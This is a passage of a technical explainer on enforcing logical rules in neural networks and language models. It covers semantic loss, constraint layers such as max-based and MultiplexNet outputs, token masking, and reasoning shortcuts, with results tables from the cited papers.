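| Individual parts are correct | 85.9% | 83.1% | 75.8% | 72.4% |

These are large gains, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. The share of valid paths also rose by 63 percentage points while the share of correct paths rose by only 23, so most of the newly valid paths were wrong.

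Even a very low loss does not guarantee that the network always follows the rule. If a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes", the network breaks "not both" only when both probabilities exceed 0.5. The forbidden combination then has a probability above 0.25, and the loss is above −ln 0.75, or about 0.288. An average loss of 0.001 therefore allows violations on up to 0.001/0.288, or about 0.35%, of the training inputs. It sets no limit on violations for other inputs. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that even a training loss of exactly zero might not carry over to new data.

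### What language models gained

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) applied the semantic loss to language models. It used the facts and rules of BeliefBank, the dataset on which the model Macaw called a pine a vertebrate. It defined the probability of a fact as the probability that the model being trained answers "yes" to a question such as "Is an albatross a bird?"

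The researchers trained a version of Macaw on facts about seven subjects, including an albatross and a daffodil, and tested it on 85 others. Consistency in the table is 1 minus the violation rate. F1 measures factual accuracy, with 1 as the best score, and suits this dataset, where about 90% of the statements are false.

| Training | Consistency, training subjects | Consistency, new subjects | F1, new subjects |
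|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary loss on some of the facts | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Semantic loss on the same facts, with the rules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

On new subjects, a separate program that corrects the untrained model's answers reached a consistency of 0.91, so building the rules into training worked better. But the comparison with ordinary training is less impressive than it looks, because the rules can supply labels that the ordinarily trained model never received. For example, if an albatross is labelled as a bird in the training data, and the rule is that birds can fly, the only permitted combination is that an albatross is a bird and can fly. The semantic loss is then −ln(p₁p₂) = −ln p₁ − ln p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the two statements. This is the ordinary loss for two labelled facts.

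When Calanzone and colleagues gave both models three quarters of all the facts about the seven subjects, both reached a consistency of 0.98 on the new subjects. The rules are evidently an easy way to produce labels. But the trained weights may not contain anything like the rules. Calanzone and colleagues suggest that the models did well on the new subjects because these resemble the training subjects.

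Results depend heavily on which rules the model is trained on. The next table gives Llama-2-7B's results on the new subjects after training on implications, on negation ("exactly one of a statement and its negation is true"), or on both.

| Rules in training | Consistency with implications | Consistency with negation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Implications | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
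| Negation | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The model trained on implications gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Calanzone and colleagues also tested it on EntailmentBank, a collection of true science statements. When asked for "yes" or "no", it answered "yes" to 2,557 statements, never answered "no", and gave an unusable answer to the other 78. Its consistency score was 0.99, but a model that answers "yes" to every statement cannot break a rule of the form "if these statements are true, so is that one".

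The model trained on both kinds of rule performed best overall on BeliefBank. On EntailmentBank, it was less consistent than the untrained model on the simplest chains of reasoning (0.69 compared with 0.87) and slightly more consistent on the longest (0.69 compared with 0.63). When asked for "true" or "false", it rejected 1,756 of the 2,635 true statements. The gains therefore held for facts similar to those in training but were much less certain for other facts.

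### Layers that cannot break the rule

A final layer can enforce the rule "every dog is an animal" with a single operation. Suppose a network scores a picture 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "animal". With a threshold of 0.7, it would label the picture a dog but not an animal. The final layer in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) replaces the "animal" score with the larger of the two, so both scores become 0.8 and the picture gets both labels.

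The larger of two numbers is never below either of them, so "animal" always scores at least as high as "dog", and no single threshold can accept "dog" while rejecting "animal". This proves compliance for every input and every setting of the weights. The guarantee still holds after retraining or compression, and rounding can't break it, because taking a maximum only selects one of two existing numbers. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz present the method as an alternative to verification, which scales badly, and to testing, which gives no guarantee.

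The layer has no information about which of the two scores was wrong. Its adjustment corrects the error if the picture shows a dog, but if the picture shows a dog-shaped cloud, two scores are now wrong instead of one. Lowering "dog" to 0.6 would also satisfy the rule, but that change would suit the cloud and not the dog.

The layer also changes what the network learns. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "animal". The layer raises "animal" to 0.3, and since a cat is an animal, training should raise it further. With the ordinary loss, training does this by raising the "dog" score, and the network's own "animal" score gets no correction. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that the "dog" score can contribute to "animal" only when the picture shows a dog. Training then lowers "dog" and raises "animal".

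Their method extends to rules with several conditions, such as "if a scan shows the abdomen but not its middle or upper part, it shows the lower part". It requires that no label depend on its own absence. The layer only adds labels, so it can't enforce a rule that two labels can't both apply, which would require removing one.

*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) covers a wider range of rules by giving the network one output branch for each permitted case. Suppose an output must be at least 2 or at most −2. For a raw output z, one branch computes ReLU(z) + 2 and the other computes −ReLU(−z) − 2. If z is 1.5, the branches give 3.5 and −2, both allowed. The network learns which branch to use, and a bad choice makes the answer less accurate but can't break the rule.

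Hoernle and colleagues' training method evaluates every branch of a rule, so the computation grows with the number of branches. For example, a rule that forbids both labels from being on in each of 20 separate pairs can be satisfied in two ways for each pair, with either the first label off or the second. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, branches.

When a network must choose one label, the simplest design that guarantees "exactly one" is to output only the label with the highest score. If the only labels are "mammal" and "reptile", this design mislabels every frog. Adding "neither" as a third option makes a correct label possible, and the guarantee for "mammal" and "reptile" becomes "not both".

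A layer that expresses a rule doesn't always enforce it. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo, 2023) adds a layer with fixed weights to express the rule that exactly one class is on. The layer switches each class on if all the others are off. If exactly one class is on before the layer, only that class is on after it. If two are on, none is on afterwards, and by the same formula, if none is on, all of them are on afterwards. Breaking the rule therefore raises the loss during training, after which Baugh and colleagues remove the layer.

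The remaining network classified birds into 200 species from lists of their features and gave exactly the right species for every example in the test set. This result doesn't guarantee that it would do so on other inputs. When Baugh and colleagues forced the network's weights to a few fixed values to extract readable rules, its score fell from 1.000 to 0.225. They think this was mainly because the network no longer kept the species mutually exclusive.

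### Masking forbidden tokens

Language models produce one token at a time, so the usual way to constrain them is masking. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens would break the rule and sets their logits to minus infinity. This gives them a probability of exactly zero, which softmax never does with finite logits.

Suppose a model fills in a form with two fields, "mammal" and "reptile", and would answer "yes" to them with independent probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. To enforce "not both", a program can forbid "yes" in the second field if the first contains "yes". Alternatively, a layer could remove the forbidden combination, which has a probability of 0.28, and divide the probabilities of the other three combinations by 0.72 so that they add up to 1.

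| Method | Mammal only | Reptile only | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Remove "both" and rescale | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Masking, "mammal" first | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Masking, "reptile" first | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0 |

All three constrained versions obey the rule, but masking favors whichever field comes first. Rescaling avoids this and preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted answers. However, it requires adding up the probabilities of all permitted combinations, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Marconato and colleagues describe systems that reduce this work by compiling the rule into a compact circuit. For free text, though, there are usually far too many possible continuations to add up.

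Masking can enforce a rule only if the program can recognise violations. It works well for a form, because the forbidden strings are known in advance. In an essay, a model can imply that a gecko is a mammal without using the word "mammal", so blocking that word doesn't rule out the error. The program also needs a record of the model's earlier answers to prevent contradictions between separate conversations.

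These designs establish only one of the four claims about a network and a rule, compliance, and only for the whole system with its layer or mask in place. The network underneath may break the rule constantly. It would be useful for developers to record how often the layer corrects the network's output, since a "dog" score above the "animal" score is a sign that the network has made an error.

### Right answers from misread inputs

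Guaranteeing that a network's symbols obey a rule does not guarantee that the symbols have their intended meanings. Suppose a network reads two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1, as the values a and b. A fixed layer then outputs "a XOR b", which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The training data give the correct output for each pair of pictures but don't label the individual digits.

| Digits in the pictures | Digits the network reads | Output | Correct output |
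|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

This network misreads every picture, but its final answer is always correct. Its output equals a XOR b by construction, so it also passes any check of the rule. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a *reasoning shortcut*, meaning a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but whose symbols don't match the facts they are named after. More data of the same kind can't remove the shortcut, because the network makes no errors to learn from. The rule "not both" has the same weakness, since a network that calls every dog a reptile and every lizard a mammal never breaks it.

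Shortcuts also occur in practice. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports them in a network trained on three-bit XOR with DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with a fixed logic layer.

A network that confuses two symbols can become dangerous when another task uses the same symbols. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops every time it should. But if an ambulance uses the same network with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on towards the pedestrian. A formal proof that the car stops whenever the network detects a pedestrian would also be misleading, because this network detects pedestrians as red lights.

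XOR is a small enough problem that its shortcuts can be counted. The pairs 00 and 11 have the same output, so the network can read either pair as 00 or 11 and still get the output right. The same is true of 01 and 10. With two possible readings for each of the four pairs, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to read them that fit all the labels, and 15 of these are wrong. Marconato and colleagues show that if the design forces the network to read each picture separately, only two remain, the correct one and the one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

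A second task can rule out more shortcuts. If the network must also give the correct value of "a and b", the shortcut of flipping both digits no longer works, because it turns 00 into 11 and changes that value from 0 to 1.

| Outputs the network must get right | Readings that fit, pictures read together | Readings that fit, pictures read separately |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 16 | 2 |
| XOR and "and" | 4 | 1 |

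Marconato and colleagues describe a theorem that makes such counts useful. Under certain assumptions about the data and the logic layer, if no wrong reading of the symbols fits the labels, any network that fits the labels as well as possible must read the symbols correctly. But if more than one reading fits and nothing restricts the network, its outputs can be perfect while its symbols are as wrong as they could be, even with unlimited data.

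Disagreement between solutions can reveal a shortcut that task accuracy can't. The correct reading of the digits and the reversed one fit XOR equally well, so a system that averages them gives each digit a probability of 0.5. This uncertainty shows that the labels don't determine the digits.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the XOR example, if the network reads each picture separately, one picture labelled "0" rules out the reversed reading. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports a method that needs only one labelled example per concept. It raised the F1 score for the concepts from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits, and from 25% to 94% on a logic task called Kand-Logic. The gains are large, but both benchmarks have a small, fixed set of concepts. Nobody can write down a definition of a concept such as "pedestrian", so the labels have to serve as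 one. Whether the network recognises a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume depends on its learned weights, which the output layer doesn't constrain.
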